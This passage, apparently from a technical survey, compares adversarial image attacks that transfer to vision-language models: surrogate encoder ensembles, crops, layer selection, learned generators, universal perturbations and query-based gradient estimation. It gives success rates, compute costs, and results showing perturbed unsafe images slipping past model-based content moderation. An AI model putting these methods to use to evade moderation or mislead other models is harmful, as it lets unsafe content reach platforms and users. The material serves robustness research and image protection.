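A simple model shows how much an ensemble can help. Suppose the gradient from encoder i is s + rᵢ, where s is a direction to which all encoders respond, including the victim's, and rᵢ is peculiar to encoder i. Averaging M gradients leaves s as it was. If the peculiar parts are equally long and have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging shrinks them to

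√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

of their original length. With unrelated quirks (ρ = 0), three encoders shrink them to 58%. If ρ is 0.5, three encoders only get them down to 82%, and no number of encoders can get them below 71%.

CLIP encoders probably have similar quirks, since their developers trained them with the same method on similar data. O-Attack's results are consistent with this. On the six commercial models, its success rate rose from 60.0% with one CLIP encoder to 81.4% with three. Adding a fourth, which was a second version of an encoder already in the set, raised it only to 82.2%.

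#### Crops and patches

Random crops provide variety without extra encoders. At every step, M-Attack (Li and colleagues, 2025) cuts a random piece out of the altered harbour image, enlarges it, and compares it with a piece of the target. The patch grid lands in a different place each time, so a pattern that works in only one position soon stops helping. Each piece also has to resemble the target on its own, which spreads the target's content across the picture. In their paper's title, Li and colleagues claim over 90% success against GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, but with a looser success test. With a threshold of 0.5, Wang and colleagues measured 68.1% on GPT-4o and 23.0% on the newer GPT-5.4.

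The gradient from a single crop is noisy, so M-Attack-V2, by Zhao and colleagues, averages gradients from ten crops at each step and adds more target pictures that resemble the first. In Nie and colleagues' test, it succeeded on 65.5% of attempts, against 36.2% for the original M-Attack. It also used a fourth encoder, but judging by O-Attack's results with the same addition, the crops and extra targets probably account for most of the gain.

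FOA-Attack, by Jia and colleagues (2025), matches both the single vector that summarises each crop and the patch vectors, which are the only ones that victims such as LLaVA use. Matching patches by position would gain nothing, because the top left corner of the harbour picture may be sky while the same corner of the cake picture is a curtain. FOA-Attack instead chooses which patches to compare using optimal transport, the pairing method described earlier. It succeeded 5 to 8 percentage points more often than M-Attack, but Wang and colleagues found that it took 245 seconds per image, compared with 105 for M-Attack.

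#### Encoders trained in different ways

If CLIP encoders share quirks, adding other kinds of encoder should help more than adding another CLIP. MPCAttack (2026) combines three CLIP encoders with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, which was trained together with a language model. The attack also uses a contrastive loss, which favors an altered image that is closer to its own target than to competing examples.

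MPCAttack did about as well as M-Attack-V2 on the ten commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested, and better on the six that Wang and colleagues tested. It took less time per image in both studies. Much of its strength seems to come from its choice of encoders. When Shahgir and colleagues ran it with the same three small encoders as the other attacks, it did slightly worse than M-Attack-V2 and much worse than PRAF-Attack.

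#### Intermediate layers

All these attacks compare vectors from the final layer, where an encoder's output is most closely tied to its own training task. Victim models don't necessarily use that layer. LLaVA, for example, takes its patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer.

PRAF-Attack adds vectors from earlier layers and chooses the layers separately for each pair of pictures. Before changing any pixels, it computes which changes would move the final vector towards the target, and which would do the same for each intermediate layer. It then ranks the layers by the cosine between the two gradients:

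S(layer) = cos(∇L_final, ∇L_layer)

A layer with a high score changes the pixels in roughly the same direction as the final layer, so it adds information without interfering with the main goal. The attack uses high-scoring layers that are spaced apart, because neighbouring layers contain almost the same information.

It also uses less compute than FOA-Attack to handle patches. It compares patches at the same position and drops the worst matches, on the assumption that they show unrelated things. The target changes during the run from a coarse, blocky version to the full picture, so the attack matches the overall scene before the details.

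Wang and colleagues removed each of these components in turn and tested the result on 100 pairs and five models. Average success fell from 81.4% to 77.6% without the coarse-to-fine target, to 76.2% without the patch filter, and to 62.8% without layer selection. Removing layer selection lowered success from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4 but only from 94% to 90% on LLaVA-1.6. One would expect this gap if final-layer matching overfits to CLIP, because LLaVA-1.6 has a CLIP encoder and shares many of the same quirks.

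#### A band of late layers

O-Attack also uses more than the final layer, but only a continuous band of late layers. Nie and colleagues' CKA measurements suggest that pictures and captions are already aligned throughout this band, and that some pairs of earlier layers within it match at least as well as the final pair. The attack passes the vectors from each of these layers through CLIP's final projection, which makes them comparable with text. It then alters the harbour picture to bring its vectors closer to those of the target picture and its captions, and further from those of captions describing the harbour.

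Nie and colleagues argue that shallower layers would only add noise, because image and text features are not yet aligned there. PRAF-Attack's success with intermediate layers is consistent with this, because the attack compares images only with other images.

Two further components make the surrogates behave like a larger and more varied group. The first is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each encoder at every step, so the attack never faces exactly the same network twice. The second is a loss that penalises disagreement. If μ is the average similarity to the target over all encoders and crops, and σ² is its variance, the attack minimises

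−μ + λσ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one perturbation gives similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three encoders, and another gives 0.7 on all three. Both have an average of 0.7, but the first has a variance of 0.08 and the second has none, so the attack prefers the second. An unknown victim is like a fourth encoder, and a perturbation that already fails on one of three is a poor bet for the fourth.

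The study focuses on late layers, but they account for only about a quarter of O-Attack's gain over M-Attack. On six commercial models, M-Attack succeeded 39.7% of the time. O-Attack with only the new loss reached 59.8%, although it also used more crops than M-Attack. Adding text raised this to 60.7%, adding the late image layers to 71.2%, and adding dropout to 81.4%. Removing the text from the complete attack lowered success to 64.2%, so text matters more than the 0.9-point gain from adding it suggests. The intermediate versions have whole-number success rates for every model, so they were probably tested on about 100 pairs instead of 1,000, and differences of a few points may be chance.

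Neither O-Attack's developers nor PRAF-Attack's tested the other attack, but both teams tested MPCAttack, which allows a rough indirect comparison. PRAF-Attack beat MPCAttack by 22.5 percentage points on GPT-5.4, 2.1 on Claude 4.6 and 7.7 on Gemini 3.1. O-Attack beat it by 33.7 points on GPT-5.4, 4.9 on Claude 4.6 and 3.3 on Gemini 3.1. O-Attack is probably stronger on GPT-5.4, but the results on the other two models are inconclusive.

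### Success on commercial models

O-Attack averaged 77.1% across ten models that Nie and colleagues call frontier commercial models. Its rates ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. The rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6.

The label "frontier" is loose. Claude 4.6 is the mid-sized Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 is a preview of Flash-Lite, and four of the others have public weights, though the team reached them through a paid interface. The team's list of model identifiers includes Grok 4.1 Fast, but the results table has Grok 4.3 in its place. On 14 other models, including many small open ones, the average success rate was 81.7%. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 was the most resistant of these at 49.2%, and no earlier attack had exceeded 23.4% on it.

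Shahgir and colleagues tested newer models with PRAF-Attack, using all five of its encoders. They drew 1,000 pairs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 1,000 from ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

| Victim | ImageNet pairs | ObjectNet pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 28.3% |
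| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 45.9% |
| Six open models (average) | 72.6% | 53.6% |

These rates are much lower than O-Attack's, but we can't tell from them how O-Attack would do on the same models. Part of the difference comes from the test. Wang and colleagues' version of PRAF-Attack, with the same five encoders, succeeded on 89.5% of pairs against the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, compared with 79.2% against the 8-billion-parameter version in Shahgir and colleagues' test. If the ImageNet test is about ten points harder, that explains only about a third of the drop from 60.8% on GPT-5.4 to 31.9% on GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI's newer model is probably more resistant to this attack.

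Anthropic's models show no such trend. PRAF-Attack succeeded on 69.2% of pairs with Claude 4.6, 76.5% with Claude 4.7, and 69.1% with Claude Opus 5.5 in the harder test. Nobody outside the companies knows why OpenAI's models resist the attack better. Their encoders may differ more from CLIP, or OpenAI may have trained the models on altered images.

#### What a success looks like

An attack succeeds at the usual threshold if the victim model's description roughly matches the target's subject, but the description often gets details wrong or mixes the two pictures. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat so that models would describe it as sheep in a field. GPT-5.4's description had three sheep peeking out of a trailer, and Claude 4.6's had them in a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. When the source was a toy fire engine and the target was geese on water, Gemini 3.1's description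 of the result included the phrase "surreal, composite image". A careful user might notice that something was wrong with these descriptions.

When the threshold was raised to 0.8, which requires closely matching captions, PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 54.3% on GPT-4o and from 60.8% to 17.7% on GPT-5.4. Success rates also depend on the judge model. When Shahgir and colleagues rescored the captions from their six open models with GPT-6.1 Terra instead of Qwen3.8-27B, the average success rate rose from 72.6% to 82.4%. The two judges largely agreed on which captions were more similar, but GPT-6.1 Terra gave higher scores.

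Preventing a model from recognizing the original picture is easier than making it describe the target. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about altered photographs. M-Attack reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 29.3%, although it makes these models describe the target in only about 40% of cases. O-Attack reduced accuracy to 16.1%.

Content moderation is more worrying, because the attacker only has to hide what the picture shows. In another test, Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before O-Attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's recognition rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A platform that relies on one VLM to screen uploads would miss nearly all unsafe pictures altered this way, at least if they reached the model without further processing.

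### The effect of the perturbation budget

Transfer attacks need larger image perturbations than attacks on a known encoder. VEAttack nearly destroyed LLaVA's captions at 4/255 using gradients from LLaVA's CLIP encoder, while most transfer papers report success at 16/255. Nie and colleagues measured the effect of smaller perturbations on six commercial models.

| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
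|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The figures at 8/255 and 12/255 are whole percentages for each model, so they too probably come from about 100 pairs, but the pattern is clear for every attack. Better methods partly make up for a smaller budget. For example, O-Attack at 12/255 does nearly as well as MPCAttack at 16/255.

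A smaller perturbation budget protects some victim models more than others. Reducing the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 cut O-Attack's success rate from 77.2% to 52% on GPT-5.4 and from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5. M-Attack's success rate on Claude 4.6 fell from 42.8% to 4%. Testing at only one budget can therefore give a misleading ranking of both models and attacks.

Halving the perturbation budget seems to reduce PRAF-Attack's success more than O-Attack's. In Shahgir and colleagues' test with three encoders, it cut PRAF-Attack's success rate by almost two thirds on ImageNet pairs, and from 43.0% to 19.3% on ObjectNet. This comparison is loose because the two attacks were tested on different victim models and images. Doubling the number of steps raised the success rate at 8/255 only from 22.5% to 25.0%, which suggests that more computation is a poor substitute for a larger budget.

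A larger budget makes the changes easier to see, as Zhao and colleagues' viewing test showed. O-Attack changed pixel values by an average of about 9 steps out of 255 at a budget of 16/255, and by nearly 6 at 8/255. Someone protecting their own photographs may accept some visible noise, but an attacker who has to get past a human reviewer has more reason to use a smaller budget and accept its lower success rate.

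### What the attacks cost

Shahgir and colleagues calculated how much arithmetic 300 steps require. The three small encoders are two CLIP encoders and a DINOv2 encoder, each with about 86 million parameters.

| Attack | Encoders | TFLOPs per image | Success on six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | Three small | 56.1 | 48.5% |
| PRAF-Attack | Three small | 57.0 | 61.6% |
| PRAF-Attack | Five | 893.3 | 72.6% |
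| M-Attack-V2 | Three small | 1,366 | 50.5% |

M-Attack-V2 needs 24 times as much arithmetic as PRAF-Attack on the same encoders, because it processes ten crops at every step and also varies three target pictures. Despite the extra computation, it succeeds less often on these models.

PRAF-Attack takes almost 16 times as much compute because it uses two additional encoders. Two of its five encoders account for most of that compute. CLIP ViT-g/14 has about a billion parameters, and a gradient step through it takes about 1 TFLOP by the formula used earlier for language models. InternVL's encoder has only about 300 million parameters but processes images at a higher resolution, which it splits into about four times as many patches.

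With encoders of that size, transfer attacks lose much of their compute advantage over whole-model attacks. PRAF-Attack with five encoders takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as the same number of steps through a 7-billion-parameter VLM, instead of about one ninety-fifth, and M-Attack-V2 takes about a quarter. Such attacks are then useful mainly when the victim's weights are unavailable.

#### Seconds per image

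Nie and colleagues measured about 79 seconds per image for MPCAttack, 245 for O-Attack, 283 for M-Attack-V2 and 284 for FOA-Attack on one RTX 4090. Altering their 1,000 test images with O-Attack would take about 68 hours on that card.

Wang and colleagues measured 85 seconds for MPCAttack on A100 GPUs, 105 for M-Attack, 109 for PRAF-Attack, 140 for M-Attack-V2 and 245 for FOA-Attack. The two studies agree fairly well on MPCAttack and FOA-Attack but differ by a factor of two on M-Attack-V2, so run times from one laboratory are only a rough guide to those in another.

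The times are also a poor measure of how much arithmetic an attack needs. Five-encoder PRAF-Attack took 109 seconds, but an A100 at its maximum 16-bit speed could do the attack's 893 TFLOPs in about three. The code may use slower 32-bit arithmetic. As with VEAttack, processing one image at a time probably also leaves much of the GPU idle, so large batches should take less time per image.

#### What more steps, crops and encoders buy

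An attacker with spare compute can use it on any of the three. The PRAF-Attack figures below are averages over six open models, and the O-Attack figures are averages over six commercial ones.

| Change | Attack | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 600 steps | PRAF-Attack, three encoders | 61.6% to 66.8% | 2 times the arithmetic |
| Three to five encoders | PRAF-Attack | 61.6% to 72.6% | 16 times the arithmetic |
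| Three to five crops | O-Attack | 71.7% to 75.2% | 86 to 145 seconds |
| Five to ten crops | O-Attack | 75.2% to 81.4% | 145 to 245 seconds |

At first, adding steps improves the attack with the least extra compute. Increasing the steps to 600 added 5.2 percentage points and took another 57 TFLOPs, while using the larger set of encoders added 11 points and took another 836 TFLOPs. The gains from extra steps start to shrink at around 300, although PRAF-Attack continues to improve slowly even after 1,000. A learned starting point can replace some of the steps (see the next section).

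O-Attack took nearly three times as long with ten crops as with three, so the GPU had little idle capacity for the extra work. In Zhao and colleagues' light attack, by contrast, extra crops added almost no time. The difference is probably because O-Attack uses the billion-parameter CLIP encoder and also runs captions through the text encoders. With three crops, O-Attack took about as long as MPCAttack and succeeded about as often (71.7% against 69.7%), using three encoders instead of five.

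## Learned generators and reusable perturbations

A transfer attack such as PRAF-Attack starts again from random noise for every picture. An attacker with many pictures to alter can instead do most of the computation once, by training a generator that works on any picture or by optimising one universal perturbation for all of them.

### A generator that refines its own output

SPARK, the generator that Shahgir and colleagues trained, replaces the hundreds of gradient steps of an ordinary transfer attack with four forward passes. Its inputs are the picture to alter, the target picture's vectors from three surrogate encoders, the current perturbation and the number of the pass. It starts from random noise, and each pass corrects the result of the one before:

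h ← h + G(x, z_target, tanh(h), k)

δ = ε · tanh(h)

G is the network, k is the number of the pass, and h holds one running number per pixel value. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the perturbation δ can't exceed the budget and needs no clipping. At a budget of 16/255, a value of 0.5 in h changes the pixel value by 7.4 steps, 1.5 changes it by 14.5, and 2.5 changes it by 15.8.

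To train the network, Shahgir and colleagues used PRAF-Attack's loss:

L = −S_global + a · L_class + b · L_patch

S_global is the similarity between the final vectors of the altered picture and the target, averaged over the encoders. The other two terms measure how far apart the picture's and target's class tokens and patch vectors are in selected intermediate layers, and a and b are fixed weights. SPARK needs gradients only during training, when they continue past the pixels into the generator and are used to update its weights. Shahgir and colleagues averaged the loss over all four passes, so every pass has to produce a usable perturbation.

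The training pairs came from 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other 200 were kept for testing on unfamiliar subjects. The success rates are averages over six open models at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack | TFLOPs per image | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack, three encoders | 57.0 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 1,366 | 50.5% | 49.7% | 30.7% |
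| MPCAttack | 56.1 | 48.5% | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| SPARK, one pass | 0.161 | 42.2% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| SPARK, four passes | 0.373 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| SPARK, six passes | 0.515 | 54.9% | 42.8% | 20.7% |

With four passes, SPARK has a success rate 8 percentage points lower than PRAF-Attack's on familiar classes. Shahgir and colleagues point out that SPARK beats MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2, but it does so only on familiar classes. Both attacks do better than SPARK on unseen classes and on ObjectNet.

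Even the result on familiar classes may overstate SPARK's success. Shahgir and colleagues gave every source class one fixed target class and trained on 63 pairs for each combination. The test used new photographs but apparently the same combinations. SPARK may therefore have partly learned 800 separate conversions, such as making a terrier look like a teapot, and could do worse if the same terrier had to look like a bus.

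Repeating the passes helps more than enlarging the network. A wider network that did about as much computation in a single pass reached 43.7% on familiar classes. Four separate networks, one for each pass, reached 50.8%, although they fitted the training and validation pairs better than the shared network did. They probably learned more features specific to the surrogates. Running the trained four-pass generator for 16 passes raised success by only about one point.

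A generator is also tied to the perturbation budget it was trained for. When Shahgir and colleagues scaled down or clipped SPARK's output from 16/255 to 8/255, it succeeded at most 5.3% of the time. After they retrained it for 8/255, it reached 22.1% on familiar classes, close to PRAF-Attack's 22.5%, but only 8.9% on ObjectNet, where PRAF-Attack reached 19.3%.

### Using the generator's output as a starting point

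SPARK is more useful as a starting point for a gradient attack. PRAF-Attack normally takes 300 steps from random noise to reach 61.6%. Starting from SPARK's perturbation, it reached 63.4% after 50 steps, using about 10 TFLOPs instead of 57. After 300 steps it reached 69.0%, compared with 66.8% after 600 steps from random noise.

Starting from SPARK's perturbations also helps on subjects where SPARK does badly by itself. On ObjectNet, SPARK alone succeeds only 19.9% of the time, but starting from its perturbations raised PRAF-Attack's success rate from 43.0% to 52.0%. A perturbation that fails on its own can therefore still be a much better starting point than noise. M-Attack-V2 gained about 15 percentage points on all three test sets and MPCAttack gained 9 to 13, although SPARK wasn't trained on either attack's loss.

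Shahgir and colleagues also used the same generator, without retraining, to start the stronger five-encoder version of PRAF-Attack. On familiar classes, success rose from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon and from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5. They tested only this combination on commercial models, so it is unclear how well SPARK alone would work on them.

Long runs reduce the benefit. With 600 steps and three encoders, the gain across all test pictures ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 points for the six models, and for two of them it could have been due to chance.

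### How many images repay the training

Training took 256,000 rounds of 32 pairs each, or 8.2 million examples. Each example needs four passes through the generator and four through the surrogates, forwards and backwards, or about 1.57 TFLOPs. The total is 12.9 million TFLOPs, close to the 13.1 million that Shahgir and colleagues measured. An A100 would need about 12 hours at its maximum speed, and longer in practice.

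To find the break-even point, they compared two ways of running the five-encoder attack. They judged 100 steps from SPARK's starting point to be about as successful as 300 steps from a random one. Dividing the training cost by the saving per image gives

13,100,000 / (893.3 − 297.8 − 0.37) ≈ 22,000 images

This number depends heavily on which attack SPARK replaces or shortens. The first row below is the SPARK paper's calculation, and the other rows apply the same formula to the paper's compute figures.

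| Without SPARK | With SPARK | TFLOPs saved per image | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack, five encoders, 300 steps | Start, then 100 steps | 595 | 22,000 images |
| PRAF-Attack, three encoders, 300 steps | Start, then 50 steps | 47 | 278,000 images |
| PRAF-Attack, three encoders, 300 steps | SPARK alone | 57 | 231,000 images |
| M-Attack-V2, 300 steps | SPARK alone | 1,366 | 9,600 images |

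The last two rows do not account for differences in success. SPARK alone is weaker than PRAF-Attack on every test set, and weaker than M-Attack-V2 outside the familiar classes.

Few attackers need to perturb 22,000 images, except those who upload images in bulk and want them all to pass automatic moderation. Large collections are more common among people who perturb images for protection. A stock-photo library or an online shop may want to keep VLMs from extracting information from its images, and a CAPTCHA provider needs a steady supply of new puzzles. These users would save considerable compute time, since running the five-encoder attack on 22,000 images would keep one A100 busy for four weeks at the 109 seconds per image that Wang and colleagues measured. Developers who train models on perturbed images to make the models more robust may need even more images.

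SPARK's headline figure may not hold for these users, since a real archive is unlikely to contain only the 800 familiar classes. They could retrain the generator on their own pictures or use it only as a starting point. A shop that wants to confuse a scraper, however, doesn't care which false description the model gives. The success rates count only descriptions that match the target, so they probably understate the protection such a shop would get.

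The break-even calculation applies to whoever trains the generator. Shahgir and colleagues have published SPARK's weights, so anyone who uses them unchanged saves computation from the first image.

### AnyAttack and its disputed success

An earlier generator, AnyAttack, works from the target alone. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, encoded the target picture with a small CLIP encoder and trained a network to turn the resulting 512 numbers into noise. The attacker can add this noise to any picture. If D is the generator, E the encoder, x the target and x_r an unrelated picture, the aim is

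E(x_r + D(E(x))) ≈ E(x)

Training needs no captions or labels because every picture can serve as a target. Zhang and colleagues trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web pictures. They added each target's noise to several other pictures from the same batch and used a contrastive loss, as MPCAttack does. They then fine-tuned the generator on smaller datasets, adding two encoders for the strongest version.

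The AnyAttack paper says its attack transfers "seamlessly" to commercial systems from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three later studies, including *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that it had almost no success.

| Study | Models under attack | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Target's caption ranks first | 12.0% |
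| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Target's caption ranks in the top ten | 47.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Caption similarity above 0.3 | 6.1% |
| Nie and colleagues | Ten commercial models | Caption similarity above 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Six open models | Caption similarity of at least 0.5 | 0.4% |

The results of the three later studies differ less than their percentages suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the model's description and the target was about 0.04 for GPT-4o in Lu and colleagues' study, 0.06 for the commercial models in Nie and colleagues' study and 0.05 for the open models in Shahgir and colleagues' study. Scores this low mean that the descriptions had practically nothing to do with the target. A lower threshold counts a few more accidental matches as successes.

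These results probably differ from the original ones mainly because the tests differ. In the retrieval test, a CLIP model ranks COCO captions by how well they match the altered picture. The pictures came from ImageNet, so none of the captions was written for them. Noise that makes a harbour photograph match a caption about a child eating cake slightly better can lift that caption into the top ten, because there is no caption written for the photograph to rank above it. When a VLM describes the same picture freely, it can still describe the harbour.

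The captioning results in the original paper are consistent with this. Against InstructBLIP, AnyAttack without extra encoders scored 7.0 on CIDEr for agreement with the target's captions, while good captions score around 100. Adding the encoders raised the result on another test, SNLI-VE, from 17.5% to 44.8%, but the later studies show that this isn't enough for free descriptions.

Shahgir and colleagues also note that SPARK takes the source picture into account and AnyAttack doesn't. This must handicap AnyAttack, but it can't fully explain its lower success. The universal perturbations by Lu and colleagues, described below, also have to work on pictures that weren't used to make them, and they succeeded on 61.7% of such pictures with GPT-4o. The contrastive loss isn't enough to explain the gap either. When Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with a contrastive loss, its success fell from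 53.4% to 41.6%, still far above AnyAttack's.

The difference between 2.1% and 0.4% might be partly due to the targets, which Nie and colleagues took from COCO and Shahgir and colleagues took from ImageNet. A faulty reimplementation is an unlikely cause, at least for Nie and colleagues, who used the original code.

### One perturbation for many pictures

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a universal perturbation that would also work across models and tasks. Their untargeted version minimises the similarity between the vectors of clean and altered pictures, as VEAttack does, but averages over many pictures. The targeted version moves the vectors of all the pictures towards the vector of a chosen text. The perturbation budget is 12/255.

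To avoid relying on the quirks of a few surrogates, Huang and colleagues collected 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders with different architectures. Computing gradients through all of them at every step would be expensive, so X-Transfer uses only a quarter. It picks the encoders with the highest scores on

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

In the untargeted version, Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity the attack tries to reduce, so it is high for encoders that the perturbation has not yet fooled. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely used. In that term, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used encoder i, and n is the total for all encoders. If n is 1,000, an encoder with an Rᵢ of 0.6 and 100 uses scores 0.97, while one with an Rᵢ of 0.2 and 20 uses scores 1.03, so the attack uses the second encoder next.

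Huang and colleagues found that transfer improves as the collection grows, and that the collection's size matters more than the selection rule. They report that X-Transfer clearly beats six earlier attacks. All six are also universal, so the comparison doesn't show how much success an attacker loses by not optimising for each picture.

Lu and colleagues measured that loss directly on commercial models, using a target image instead of target text. For each of 100 targets, they optimised one perturbation on 20 photographs, then added it to 30 new ones. They did the same with FOA-Attack, except that it made a separate perturbation for each of the 20 photographs. The table gives success rates at a similarity threshold of 0.3.

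| Perturbation | GPT-4o, original photos | GPT-4o, new photos | Gemini 2.0, new photos | Claude 4.5, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, one per photo | 93.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Older universal method | 66.7% | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| Lu and colleagues' universal method | 85.5% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

Perturbations made for one photograph are nearly useless on another. In one example, FOA-Attack used a shadow in the original photograph to suggest a cat, and the perturbation failed on a photograph without that shadow. The fair comparison for a new photograph is therefore between adding the universal perturbation and running FOA-Attack again. On GPT-4o, the universal perturbation has a success rate of 61.7%, about 31 points below FOA-Attack's rate of roughly 93%. On Claude 4.5, it is only about two points below, because FOA-Attack's success rate there is only 18.0%.

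Measuring success at the low threshold of 0.3 understates the loss on new photographs. Average similarity on new photographs was 0.27 for GPT-4o, while FOA-Attack averaged 0.57 on its own photographs. If 61.7% of the new photographs scored above 0.3, an average of 0.27 means that no more than about 45% can have reached the usual threshold of 0.5.

The universal method improves on the older one mainly by making the gradients less erratic. Each gradient depends on a randomly chosen photograph, a random crop of it and a random crop of the target. Lu and colleagues average the gradient over several target crops, one of them centred on the region the encoder attends to most. Averaging over m independent crops divides the variance of the gradient by m. Going from two crops to four raised success on GPT-4o from 42.0% to 61.7%, but 16 crops did no better than four.

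The number of photographs matters more. A perturbation optimised on two photographs had a success rate of 95.0% on those two and 9.0% on new ones. Success on new photographs was still rising steeply at 20 photographs, so a larger set would probably work better.

Fang, Fang and Wang, in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, also report success with a universal perturbation on closed models, including success rates of 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude 3.5. But their attack also changes the prompt by shifting the vectors that represent its words. Users of a commercial model can't submit such vectors, so it is unclear what input these models received.

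Like SPARK, Lu and colleagues' method benefits from a learned starting point. They briefly optimised perturbations for several targets from a shared start, moved the start towards the average of the results, and repeated this many times. From this learned start, 50 rounds of optimisation on a target reached 54.7% on new photographs with GPT-4o, compared with 52.0% after 300 rounds from zero.

A universal perturbation needs far fewer uses than a generator before it saves compute over separate attacks. According to the published algorithm, each round takes one gradient step for every combination of the 20 photographs and four target crops. The full 300 rounds therefore take 24,000 steps, as many as 80 separate attacks of 300 steps each, and 50 rounds take as many as about 13 such attacks. These figures exclude the compute used to learn the starting point, which all targets share.

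However, the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for every new target, whereas SPARK accepts any target picture. Reuse also weakens the protection of an archive, because a scraper that works out the shared pattern, for example by averaging thousands of protected pictures, can subtract it from all of them.

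## Attacks that query the model instead of computing gradients

An attacker who can send images to the victim model and read its answers can change an image slightly, check whether the answer got closer to the target, and keep the changes that helped. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives.

### Estimating a gradient from two scores

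Let L(x) be a loss computed from the model's output for image x. The attacker draws a random direction u, with one number per pixel value, and nudges the image a small distance h along u and then the same distance the other way. The two-point estimate of the gradient, known as SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), is

ĝ = [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / (2h) · u

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u. If every entry of u is +1 or −1 at random, and g is the true gradient, entry i of the estimate is roughly

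ĝᵢ ≈ gᵢ + uᵢ · Σⱼ uⱼgⱼ, with j running over all the other pixel values

The first term is the correct value. The second is error from the other pixel values, which changed at the same time, and it is positive as often as negative. An estimate from two queries is therefore right on average, however large the image is, but each extra pixel value adds noise. For directions scaled like these, *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the expected squared error as (d − 1) · ‖g‖², where d is the number of pixel values.

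The remedy is to average over N random directions:

ĝ = (1/N) Σₙ [L(x + huₙ) − L(x)] / h · uₙ

Each step takes N + 1 queries, one for each of the N directions and one for the current image, which all the directions share. Averaging over the directions divides the squared error by N, and *Position* (2026) warns against judging such methods by their error without counting the queries used to reduce it.

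LLaVA-1.5 reads images of 336 × 336 pixels, so d is 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688. If every entry of the true gradient is +1 or −1, a single estimate adds noise of about 582 (√338,687) to each entry.

| Directions averaged | Queries | Noise per entry | Entries with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 582 | 50.07% |
| 100 | 101 | 58 | 50.7% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 5.8 | 56.8% |
| 338,688 | 338,689 | 1 | 84% |

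With the number of queries in the last row, the attacker could measure the gradient almost exactly by changing one pixel value at a time. At one query per second, a single PGD step would take nearly four days.

An attack can make progress with very inaccurate gradient estimates if it takes many steps. A two-query step, which estimates the gradient along one direction, moves about 460 more pixel values the right way than the wrong way. A step using the true gradient takes about the same amount of arithmetic and moves all 338,688 the right way. If the loss were close to linear, one gradient step would make as much progress as about 730 two-query steps.

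### Improving a transferred image

Queries are more useful when the starting image already partly works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Yunqing Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used queries to refine AttackVLM's transferred images. They applied the averaged formula with 100 directions per step for eight steps, or about 800 queries per image, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack needs only the victim model's text output, which it scores by the similarity between a text encoder's vectors for the answer and for the target sentence.

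| Victim | Unaltered image | Transfer alone | Transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

The queries helped most on Img2Prompt and LLaVA, where transfer alone had almost no effect. However, these results are similarity scores, and even unrelated sentences score above 0.38. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) also used a language model to judge whether answers matched the target. In its tests, UniDiffuser had an average similarity of 0.70 and a 90.0% success rate, while SmallCap, another captioning model, had an average similarity of 0.56 and a 22.1% success rate. This rough comparison suggests that most of the refined images still failed on LLaVA.

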